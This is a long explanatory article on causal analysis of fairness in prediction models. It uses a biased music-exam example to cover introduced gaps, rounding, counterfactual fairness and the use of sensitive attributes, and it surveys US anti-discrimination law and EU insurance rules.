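Of the 1,000 who fail the initial test, 50 have high aptitude and 950 have low aptitude, so the share who will pass the final test is

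0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

A model that minimises squared error will predict these two numbers, while one that minimises zero-one loss will predict that everyone who passed the first test will pass the last one and everyone who failed it will fail again.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the initial test | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| Average prediction, squared error | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.04 |
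| Predicted to pass, zero-one loss | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| Pass the final test | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With squared error, the gap is the difference in initial pass rates multiplied by the difference between the two predictions, or 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405. The outcomes have no gap, so the ITV is 0.04 under squared error and 0.05 under zero-one loss. The collider's effect appears mainly among students who failed the initial test, of whom about 14% of the women but only 5% of the men pass the final one.

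The disparity is much smaller than in the linear version because the examiners are much less biased. They fail one in ten women with high aptitude, whereas in the linear version they take the equivalent of one standard deviation off every woman's score.

### Gaps that come from rounding

Zero-one loss can create a gap without any collider, as in the hiring example, where it turns a gap of 0.012 into one of 0.6. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and it trains a model to predict hiring using only gender. The most accurate yes-or-no rule rejects every woman and accepts every man, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

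They separate the two sources of such a gap by subtracting the probability from the rounded answer. For a woman this gives 0 − 0.49 = −0.49, and for a man 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. The difference of 0.98 comes from rounding, and the remaining 0.02 was already in the outcomes. Under their assumptions, which include giving the model the sensitive attribute, the probabilities themselves add nothing. In the music test they do add something, so the same subtraction leaves three parts:

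| Example | Gap in outcomes | Added by the best probabilities | Added by rounding | Gap in yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring by gender alone | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hiring test, from degree | 0.012 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.6 |
| Music test, from initial test | 0 | 0.0405 | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

Rounding distorts predictions most when the probabilities are close to 0.5. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that picking the most likely class can distort the results even when the underlying probabilities are calibrated, and that the distortion can be no larger than the probabilities' average error. Rounding changes the hiring probabilities, which are close to 0.5, much more than the music test's 0.905 and 0.095.

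Training with squared error does not solve this problem if someone later applies a cut-off at 0.5, because the final decisions are then the same as under zero-one loss. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction would preserve the averages, but few employers would want to defend a random decision to a rejected applicant. The problem does not arise in some tasks because the answer is a quantity, such as the sum an insurer pays out.

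### What the graph can rule out

A developer can apply these criteria before building a model, or to a proprietary system whose predictions nobody outside the company can see. The developer only needs to know, for instance, that ability influences both a test score and later job performance, and doesn't need to measure ability. But the criteria can only rule out an incentive, because when a graph meets them, some set of probabilities on that graph produces a gap, but the real probabilities may not.

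For example, the construction in which one group always scores 0 has the same graph as the music-degree example, so it also meets the conditions for P-admissible losses. Yet with squared error the model would predict the average outcome, 0.2, for everyone with a score of 0, and would correctly predict +1 or −1 for everyone else. Both groups would then have an average prediction of 0.2, and the ITV would be zero. Knowing a person's group adds nothing here because the score already reveals it. The predictions still depend heavily on the group, since one group gets individual predictions and everyone in the other gets the same number, but the group averages do not show this.

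Ashurst and colleagues tested how often graphs that meet the criteria lead to a gap by generating random models with six variables, 1,000 for each criterion, and giving every variable a random distribution. Among the models that met the criterion for arbitrary losses, 20% had an ITV above 0.01, a low threshold, under zero-one loss. Among those that met the stricter criterion, 16% had an ITV above 0.01 under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference. These results show that introduced gaps are not limited to hand-picked examples, but they don't estimate how common such gaps are in practice, because real graphs and probabilities are not random draws.

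The theorems also apply only to optimal predictors. A model that is too simple or trained on too little data can introduce a gap that the graph appears to rule out. Even when a graph fails the criteria, the only guarantee is that at least one optimal predictor introduces no gap. For example, when two answers are equally good under zero-one loss, another optimal predictor may introduce a gap by breaking the tie differently for inputs that are more common in one group.

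### Amplified bias in trained models

Most studies of trained models start with outcomes that already differ between groups, so they measure how much a model amplifies a gap, not whether it creates one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data increased the racial disparity in those data by 20.58%. Plecko and Bareinboim separated the influence of race by causal path, using COMPAS's own predictions for the same county. They found no statistically detectable direct effect of race on reoffending, but a significant direct effect on the predictions. This result is closer to the music degree example because the predictions contain an effect that was not detected in the outcomes, although it concerns one path and not the overall gap.

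Automated marking shows a smaller effect with a different cause. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to mark answers to five questions from the California Science Test. Their measure, which is almost the same as ITV, is the gap between English learners and other students in the predicted rate of top marks, minus the same gap in the human marks. The models widened the gap by 0.0073 to 0.0156, or 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size.

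A collider is an unlikely explanation here. Human raters mark the written answer, so once we know the full text, a student's language status should tell us little more about the mark. If so, the three-line proof shows that there is no incentive for the model's probabilities to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute the amplification to scarce data. Top-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of the data, so errors on them barely affect the average loss. The results of adding 20 more real answers of this kind to the training data only partly support this explanation. The amplification fell by a third or more on three questions, hardly changed on a fourth and rose slightly on the fifth. Rounding may also contribute, since the models output a single mark.

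Image datasets are a closer parallel to the music degree. Researchers sometimes balance them so that, for instance, half of the images labeled "cooking" show women, and the data then pass the label check. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) explains how bias can survive this balancing. If most of the women who cook wear hairnets, most of the men who cook do not, and nobody has annotated hairnets, a model may still associate cooking with women. The hairnet has the same role as the initial music score, because both the activity and the person's gender influence it.

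Tokas and colleagues also note that several standard measures of bias amplification are always zero on balanced data, because they detect only existing associations that the model has strengthened. A measure called leakage avoids this by comparing how accurately a second model can identify gender from the true labels and from the first model's predictions. In the yes-or-no music test, someone who knows a student's final result can guess the student's gender correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 52.5% for someone who knows the zero-one prediction.

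In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy to train a model that predicts admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, from numerical representations of the application texts. They then changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications. The model's predictions were 0.64 points (± 0.56) lower for the male versions than for the female versions. The officers themselves showed no significant bias. After adjustment for 396 features that they consider relevant, men's and women's scores differed by 0.17 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Models trained on a broader set of features showed virtually no bias.

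For linear models, Isley and colleagues calculate the bias as the average change in the inputs when someone changes the signs of gender, multiplied by the model's learned weights for those inputs. In the linear music degree, changing a woman into a man raises X by 1 and the weight on X is 0.8, so the bias is 0.8. This product can be nonzero even when the label is fair, because if the inputs leave out something that matters for the outcome, the model puts weight on whatever is correlated with the missing factor. Isley and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why a hiring tool at Amazon marked down résumés that contained words such as "women's", which most people attribute to prejudice in past hiring decisions.

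Their case differs from the music degree, where the missing information (aptitude) is unrelated to gender but gender distorts its only measurement. In the admissions data, the missing features are probably correlated with gender, so gender acts as a proxy for them. The text also reveals an applicant's gender almost perfectly. By the proof above, a well-trained model with such inputs should roughly reproduce each group's average score. Isley and colleagues therefore probably measured an effect of gender on individual predictions, not a positive ITV.

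Other research studies errors that a theory of optimal predictors leaves out. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias amplification" to mean that the gap in test error between two groups is larger when one model learns from both than when each group has its own model. The paper shows mathematically that model size and the amount of data affect this gap, and that stopping training early or choosing the right penalty on large parameters can reduce it. In the music degree example, such a penalty would push the slope below 0.8, which would narrow the gap only by making the predictions worse.

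Language models can introduce a gap that no optimal predictor would have. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four of them to choose which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields in each patient's record determined the patient's risk. Others differed between two hidden groups but had no bearing on risk. These fields were therefore not requisite, and the graph rules out an incentive to introduce a gap. Each model saw 80 patients with their risk scores as examples. Wu and Xiao then replaced a patient's irrelevant values with those the same patient would have had in the other group. This changed the probability that the model chose the patient by about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. For a Bayesian regression fitted to the same 80 examples,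 the average change was zero.

The format of the values accounts for part of this. When Wu and Xiao displayed the irrelevant fields as "level 1" to "level 4", the effect was 5 to 17 points larger than when they displayed them as arbitrary two-letter codes, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. A higher level apparently counted as a sign of greater need, though the examples did not support this. Wu and Xiao recommend that auditors start with ordered fields that vary with group membership, such as area deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers.

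## What changes when the model is given the sensitive attribute

The music degree model underpredicts women's final scores because a low initial score may come from low aptitude or from the examiners' penalty, and the score alone does not show which. One remedy is to add gender to the model's inputs, which breaks the rule of fairness through unawareness but lets the model learn to correct for the penalty.

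### How the second input cancels the bias

A linear predictor with both inputs has the form Ŷ = θ_X X + θ_A A. With X = αA + βM and Y = γM, its average squared error is

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] = (γ − θ_X β)² + (θ_X α + θ_A)²

As before, the first part is the error from misjudging aptitude and the second is the error from treating the examiners' bias as aptitude. When the initial score was the only input, θ_A was zero and a single slope had to balance the two parts. With two coefficients, both parts can be zero:

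θ_X = γ/β and θ_A = −αγ/β

Substituting these values gives

Ŷ = (γ/β)(αA + βM) − (αγ/β)A = γM

With the earlier numbers (α = 0.5, β = γ = 1), the predictor is Ŷ = X − 0.5A. It subtracts half a point from every man's initial score and adds half a point to every woman's. The average squared error falls from 0.2 to 0, and the gender gap in average predictions falls from 0.8 to 0. The weight on the initial score rises from 0.8 to 1 because the score, once adjusted for gender, measures aptitude perfectly.

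| Student | Initial score X | Prediction from X only | Prediction from X and A | Final score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of average aptitude | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman of average aptitude | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman with aptitude 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

If the college again gives scholarships to students with above-average predictions, half of the men and half of the women get one, compared with 69% and 31% before.

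The model can correct for the first examiners' bias without prior information about its existence or size. The regression estimates the correction from past students with the same initial score, among whom women's final scores were one point higher than men's. The correction therefore relies on the dependence between gender and final score that appears when we condition on the collider.

Adding gender as an input adds an arrow A → Ŷ to the graph, so gender now affects the prediction along two paths. Through the initial score, a man gains one point over an equally able woman, and through the new arrow he loses one. Training sets the weight on A so that the two effects cancel exactly. Chiappa and Isaac observe that the predictor without gender as an input is the one that uses gender to form a decision, although only implicitly.

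### Counterfactual fairness

The two predictors also differ in counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kusner and colleagues illustrated with red cars. In the notation of the music degree, it requires that, for every person with inputs x and attribute a, every alternative value a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(M) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(M) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A ← a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and let its effects follow. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, so the definition compares her with herself rather than with a man who has similar records.

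The calculation has three steps. Take the woman of average aptitude, whose initial score was −0.5.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden variable from what we know about her. Since X = 0.5A + M, her aptitude is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.
2. Action: change A from −1 to +1 and leave her aptitude as it is.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on gender. Her initial score becomes 0.5, and we apply the model to the new values.

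The predictor that uses only the initial score fails again because its output changes from −0.4 to 0.4. The predictor with both inputs passes because it gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for her as a woman and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for her as a man. The result is the same for any student and any nonzero coefficients, because the first prediction always contains a multiple of A and the second is always γM. Kusner and colleagues state as a lemma that, in a linear model with this graph, least-squares regression on X alone is not counterfactually fair, but regression on X and A is.

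An audit that doesn't recompute the initial score gets the opposite answer. Suppose an auditor changes the woman's recorded gender to male but leaves her initial score at −0.5. The first predictor still gives −0.4 and so appears fair, while the second changes from 0 to −1 and so appears to penalise men. But the edited record describes a different person, a man who scored −0.5 even with the examiners' help, so his aptitude must be −1. Kusner and colleagues warn that comparing people who share the same inputs in this way will usually find an effect of A even when the predictor is counterfactually fair.

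*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes an audit that recomputes the inputs and then counts how many decisions change. If the college awards scholarships using the initial score alone, women with an aptitude between −0.5 and 0.5 are refused scholarships they would have received as men. If aptitude follows a bell curve, these women make up 38% of all women and 55% of those refused.

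Methods other than regression on both inputs can achieve counterfactual fairness. Any predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A is counterfactually fair, but the college has no record of aptitude, the one useful variable that qualifies. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions a later method that averages the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person, weighting each by the probability of that value of the attribute. Applied to the predictor that uses only the initial score, this method gives the average of 0.8(M + 0.5) and 0.8(M − 0.5), which is 0.8M. This prediction is counterfactually fair and has an average squared error of 0.04. However, the college would need to know the size of the examiners' bias to compute the counterfactual scores, whereas the regression estimates it from the data.

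In the music degree example, the counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity, and the other predictor satisfies neither criterion. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this holds generally: every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and every algorithm that satisfies demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. If they were right, checking for counterfactual fairness would not require a causal model.

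Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejected the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, points out that an equation such as X = 0.5A + M makes the strong assumption that the same M would have entered the score whatever the person's gender. Suppose instead that a student's performance at the initial test, after removing the examiners' bias, would have been different had she been a man, and that the two performances have a correlation of ρ. A woman whose corrected score is m would then, as a man, have had a corrected score with a mean of ρm and a variance of 1 − ρ². The prediction X − 0.5A would still have the same distribution among men and women, so it would satisfy demographic parity, but it would be counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test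 both as a man and as a woman.

Silva's counterexample shows that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, because a predictor can give both groups the same distribution of predictions while individual predictions would still change with the attribute. The relationship between the two criteria also depends on how random disturbances are treated. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that these disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework, would have been drawn again in the counterfactual world. Under that assumption, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity among people who share the same value of a variable calculated from their inputs and their attribute.

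### What carries over to nonlinear models

Few real tests follow a linear equation without noise. Ashurst and colleagues prove a more general result, as a corollary of their theorem on P-admissible losses, those for which the expected outcome is an optimal prediction:

If the model's inputs include A and the loss is P-admissible, at least one optimal predictor always has ITV ≤ 0, whatever the graph.

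The second line of the three-line proof requires that knowing the group does not change the expected outcome once we know the inputs. This is always true when the group is itself an input. Each group's average prediction then equals its average outcome, whatever the shape of the relationships and whether or not anyone knows the graph.

The result is about optimal predictors, but it also holds in the training data for ordinary least-squares regression with a constant and a gender term. The errors average zero among the men and among the women, even when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. A penalty on large coefficients can undo this by shrinking the gender term.

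Plecko and Bareinboim prove a version for separate causal paths. Under their assumptions, A affects the best score along each path exactly as much as it affects the outcome along that path. One assumption is that no hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome. The music degree example violates this assumption because aptitude is hidden and influences both. The overall gap in predictions still matches the gap in outcomes (both are zero), but the effects along the separate paths don't match, because gender has two opposite effects on the prediction and none on the final score.

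For a model trained with squared error on the yes-or-no version of the music degree, we can repeat the earlier calculation separately for each gender. Of the 525 men who passed the initial test, 500 have high aptitude, and of the 475 women who passed, 450 do. All 475 men who failed have low aptitude, but 50 of the 525 women who failed have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test 95% of the time and low-aptitude students 5% of the time, so the best predictions are:

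| Initial test | Without gender | Men, with gender | Women, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

When the model is given gender, its average prediction, weighted by the share of the group that gets each prediction, is 0.5 for men (0.525 × 0.907 + 0.475 × 0.050) and 0.5 for women (0.475 × 0.903 + 0.525 × 0.136). Without gender, the averages were 0.52 and 0.48, so including it removes the introduced gap of 0.04.

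Ashurst and colleagues' table gives 0.01 for men who failed the initial test, but this must be a slip. Their probabilities give 0.05, and a prediction of 0.01 would lower the men's average to 0.48 and leave a gap.

Although the averages are now equal, women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower prediction than before, 0.903 instead of 0.905, because a pass is weaker evidence of aptitude for a woman than for a man. Among those who pass, 5.3% of women and 4.8% of men have low aptitude. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed may consider this unfair, even though women who failed gain more than these women lose.

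We can also compare men and women who have the same aptitude, by averaging over their chances of passing and failing the initial test.

| Average prediction | Men, without gender | Women, without gender | Men, with gender | Women, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High aptitude | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.907 | 0.826 |
| Low aptitude | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.174 |
| All students | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

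Giving the model the sensitive attribute barely helps high-aptitude women, the only people the first examiners wronged. Their average prediction rises from 0.824 to 0.826 and remains 0.081 below that of high-aptitude men. The overall averages for women and men become equal because predictions rise for low-aptitude women and fall for low-aptitude men, which puts these women 0.081 above these men.

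So the model with both inputs is not counterfactually fair in this version. A high-aptitude woman whom the examiners failed gets a prediction of 0.136, but as a man she would have passed and got a prediction of 0.907. Unlike a score in the linear version, a fail does not show which women have high aptitude, so the model can only slightly raise the predictions for all women who failed.

### Cut-offs

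If the college turns these predictions into acceptances, it may bring back the gap that adding gender removed. With a cut-off at 0.5, it accepts everyone who passed the initial test and rejects everyone who failed, because 0.136 is still below 0.5. It accepts 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, just as it would if the model did not know gender. Most of this gap of 0.05 was already in the probabilities when the model did not know gender, whereas all of it comes from rounding when the model does.

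Other cut-offs can produce much larger gaps. If the college accepts only students with a prediction of at least 0.905, it takes every man who passed and no women, because the women who passed have a prediction of 0.903. At 0.1, it takes every woman but still only 52.5% of the men. When gender was not an input, men and women with the same test result always got the same decision, so no cut-off could produce a gap larger than 0.05. This example is extreme because the model gives only four different predictions, but in general, two groups can have the same average prediction and very different shares of people above a cut-off.

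Plecko and Bareinboim used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to examine the effect of a cut-off. A model with race among its inputs predicted each patient's risk, and the rule they modelled kept the half of patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. In the outcomes, the direct effect of race was already towards less acute care for African-American patients, and the cut-off increased it. The effects along the other paths were in the opposite direction.

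They argue that the law should treat the two sources of a gap separately when an employer pleads business necessity. They suggest a weak form of this excuse, which covers only the difference that exists in the outcomes, and a strong form, which also covers any increase caused by the cut-off. The weak form would not excuse the 0.05 gap in the music test, since rounding produces all of it.

### Tests that are less reliable for one group

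The initial test can disadvantage women even if the examiners mark them fairly on average. Suppose Y = M and the initial score is aptitude plus random error, with no penalty for anyone. The test's reliability is the share of its score variance that comes from aptitude. Suppose this is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, perhaps because the examiners have less experience with the pieces women tend to choose.

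If aptitude and the errors follow bell curves, the best prediction for a student is the initial score multiplied by the reliability for that student's gender. These predictions average zero in both groups, so there is no introduced gap. But their variance within each group equals that group's reliability, so women's predictions are closer to the average, with a standard deviation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 compared with √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for men.

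| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Predicted more than one standard deviation of aptitude above average | 13% | 8% |
| Actually more than one standard deviation above average | 16% | 16% |

Among students whose true aptitude is 1, the average prediction is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. A college that looks for outstanding students will therefore find fewer women, though just as many women as men are outstanding. Among students whose true aptitude is −1, the average prediction is −0.8 for men and −0.5 for women, so weak female students benefit. The yes-or-no test had the same pattern because it was also less accurate for women.

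Leaving gender out reverses this problem. A model without gender ranks students by their initial score, and women's scores are more spread out because they contain more error. If the college selects everyone with a score above 1.5, it takes 14% of women and 9% of men. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that when a selector ignores group membership and picks fewer than half of the candidates, the group with the more precise estimates is under-represented. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports that when a selector adjusts for the difference in precision, the group with the noisier estimates is under-represented instead.

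Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether this adjustment amounts to discrimination. Edmund Phelps's 1972 model assumes that employers pay each worker the productivity they expect, given the worker's test score and group. If the groups differ only in how well the test measures productivity, they earn the same on average, although two people from different groups with the same score may be paid differently. Aigner and Cain disputed Phelps's interpretation in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). According to the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), they held that this outcome "does not constitute economic discrimination" and reserved the term for when equally productive groups receive different average pay. That can happen if employers dislike risk and pay less when they are less certain about a worker's productivity.

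By that definition, the music model with both inputs does not discriminate, and a zero ITV reflects the same view. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes an inequality that the definition leaves out. People with equal true ability are not treated equally, although people with equal expected ability are. The college could reduce this inequality by giving women a better test, and changing the model's inputs is no substitute for that.

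### When the outcome is biased too

Every version so far assumes that the final examiners are fair. If they also favour men, the graph gains an arrow A → Y, and the final score becomes

Y = γM + ηA

where η is the size of their bias. There is no noise, so the initial score and gender together still reveal aptitude exactly, as M = (X − αA)/β. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (γ/β)X + (η − αγ/β)A

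The final score Y = γM + ηA is a linear function of the two inputs, so the regression fits it with no error and Ŷ = Y. The model removes the first examiners' bias but reproduces the final examiners' bias in full. If η = 0.5, women's predictions and final scores are both one point lower than men's on average. The ITV is zero, but changing a woman into a man would raise her prediction by one point, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

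Kusner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a university that predicts graduates' success. Their supplement gives the coefficient on the hidden variable as γ minus a term that depends on both biases. That cannot be the least-squares solution, because an exact fit exists and any coefficient other than γ would leave an error. Their conclusion does not depend on this coefficient, since the term ηA remains in the prediction either way.

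An indirect effect on the outcome causes the same failure. If a low initial score discourages students and lowers their final score, the first examiners' bias reaches Y through X. A model with both inputs will then also reproduce that part of the bias.

When outcomes are biased, adding the attribute can widen the gap in predictions between groups. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers score applicants who have degrees in either maths or statistics. They think the two degrees are equally good and give each a 5, but they add a point for men and take one off for women. Four-fifths of the mathematicians are men and four-fifths of the statisticians are women. A model given only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. Its average predictions for men and women differ by 0.72, compared with 2 in the reviewers' scores. With gender as a second input, the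 model would stop penalising statistics, but it would reproduce the reviewers' scores exactly, including the gap of 2.

Kusner and colleagues avoid this by estimating what the inputs would be without the influence of the attribute A, then predicting the outcome from those estimates alone. In the music degree example, this means regressing the final score on X − αA, which gives γM even when the final examiners are biased.

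One test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from an entrance exam, earlier grades, race and sex. It assumed that race and sex affected all three kinds of marks. A model with every input had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.873, compared with 0.894 for one without race and sex and 0.918 for one corrected for their effects. The most accurate model therefore used race and sex directly, and under the test's causal assumptions it was not counterfactually fair. In the original music degree example, the fairest predictor is also the most accurate because the outcome itself is fair.

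Some effects of A on the outcome may be legitimate. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) gives the example of a licensing authority that predicts accident rates from driving ability. Severe visual impairment is a protected characteristic that also makes driving more dangerous. A prediction that reflects this added danger is not counterfactually fair, but Beigang considers it fair. Beigang instead proposes causal relevance fairness, which requires only that A's effect on the prediction be no larger than its effect on the outcome.

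The two criteria agree when A has no effect on the outcome, as in the music degree, but disagree when the final examiners are biased. In that case, the model with both inputs satisfies Beigang's criterion because gender affects the prediction exactly as much as it affects the final score. The numbers are the same whether an effect comes from poor eyesight or from prejudiced marking, so the criterion is suitable only when the outcome is a fair measure.

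Silva discusses a harder case, in which the outcome is accurate but arises from unfair conditions. A business owner from an ethnic minority may be more likely to default on a loan because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair prediction would leave out the effect of this prejudice, but the risk is real, and a failed loan could leave the owner in debt. Silva grants that this objection is better motivated than most, and suggests that lenders still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. Silva also suggests that governments or charities share the cost of failure, so that it does not fall mainly on the applicant.

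## When the attribute may not be used at prediction

The predictor that combines the initial score with gender removes the bias in the music degree, but it needs every new student's gender. It also gives a man and a woman with the same score different predictions, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. A developer who complies by deleting gender from the inputs ends up with the earlier model and its gap of 0.8.

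### The American ban on adjusting test scores

The conflict is sharpest in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), that makes it unlawful in hiring, referral and promotion to change test results or set different pass marks because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The gender correction in Ŷ = X − 0.5A is hard to describe as anything but an adjustment by sex. The provision would not govern the college's scholarships, but it would apply to an orchestra that used the same test to hire players.

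Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. Public employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers, and they converted each person's score into a percentile rank among people of the same racial or ethnic group. Shortly before the ban, a committee of the National Academies had recommended continuing to use score adjustments, possibly of this kind, in referrals.

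In the linear music degree, ranking students within their own gender would exactly correct the penalty. The penalty lowers every woman's score by the same amount, so ranking women by score also ranks them by aptitude. Whether race norming corrected anything in the real test depends on whether the gap in scores reflected a gap in job performance, and the scores alone are not enough to determine that.

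Some specialists in personnel selection read the ban narrowly. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, describes it as aimed at adjustments made after the fact solely to remove a test's adverse impact (its tendency to exclude one group disproportionately). On this reading, an employer may use group membership if it makes prediction more accurate without increasing adverse impact. The two-input predictor meets both conditions. But the statute contains no exception for accuracy and does not mention the employer's purpose, so an employer who relied on this reading would take a considerable risk.

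### Whether interpreting a score by gender is unequal treatment

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the law restricts the use of protected characteristics less than designers of algorithms commonly assume. The music degree example shows why someone might want to use them. A woman and a man who both score 0.5 on the initial test score 1 and 0 respectively on the final test. Their equal initial scores are evidence of different ability, so a rule that treats those scores the same way favours the man. The regression also has no target for how many women should succeed. If the first examiners marked fairly, gender would have no weight in it.

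The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets federal law for the executive branch, takes the opposite view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The office reads both Title VII and the Constitution as guaranteeing equal treatment, not equal outcomes. In the office's view, a decision that takes race into account is therefore discrimination even when it is meant to offset a disparity, and it burdens members of other groups. The office would allow race-based remedies, at most, for specific instances of past discrimination.

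Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the fire department threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

Much of this reasoning concerns employers who want to change the racial balance of their workforce, which is not the purpose of the two-input regression. The rest of the objection applies fully, because the regression classifies each individual by sex and changes the result accordingly. The disagreement is about whether to treat people as alike based on their record or their ability. The regression would also reproduce any bias of the final examiners, so a court has reason to want more evidence about the first examiners than a coefficient.

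### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

A model that uses only the initial score complies with the 1991 ban because it treats equal scores the same regardless of group. It could still violate the rules on disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also prohibits neutral-looking requirements that disadvantage one group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the requirements are related to the job.

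The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, apply this principle to tests. Their text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations treats a test with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, usually with a validation study, such as one showing that test scores correlate with job performance. The initial music score would do well in such a study, since its correlation with the final score is 0.89. But the Guidelines also have a separate provision on unfairness for cases where one group gets lower scores and the difference does not show up in performance, which closely matches the music degree.

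Federal agencies have been abandoning this approach since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes that December. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Education Department dropped its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar step in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines to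 the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unamended and that private and state-law claims survive. But if courts adopted the office's reading, a challenge to the biased music test would be hard to win. The office presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, and it requires the challenger to identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. The two-input predictor causes no disparity and is more accurate, but an employer could not lawfully adopt it because it adjusts scores by sex.

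A challenger also needs data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are best placed to look for less discriminatory alternatives, if they can get testing data. The EEOC wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report the demographics of their workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports contain no test scores, so they could not expose a biased test by themselves, but they help challengers decide where to look.

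### Insurance prices and sensitive data in Europe

European law restricts insurers in a similar way. A 2004 directive on equal treatment let member states permit different premiums for men and women if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this exemption in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case because it had no time limit. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women the same premiums under new contracts, however well sex predicts claims.

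The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers collect data on sex for internal purposes. They also allow prices based on factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are true risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers may use engine size even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This test would exclude a pure proxy, but a biased measurement could pass it. Red cars predict accidents within every racial group, yet the insurer who charges more for them still overcharges one group on average.

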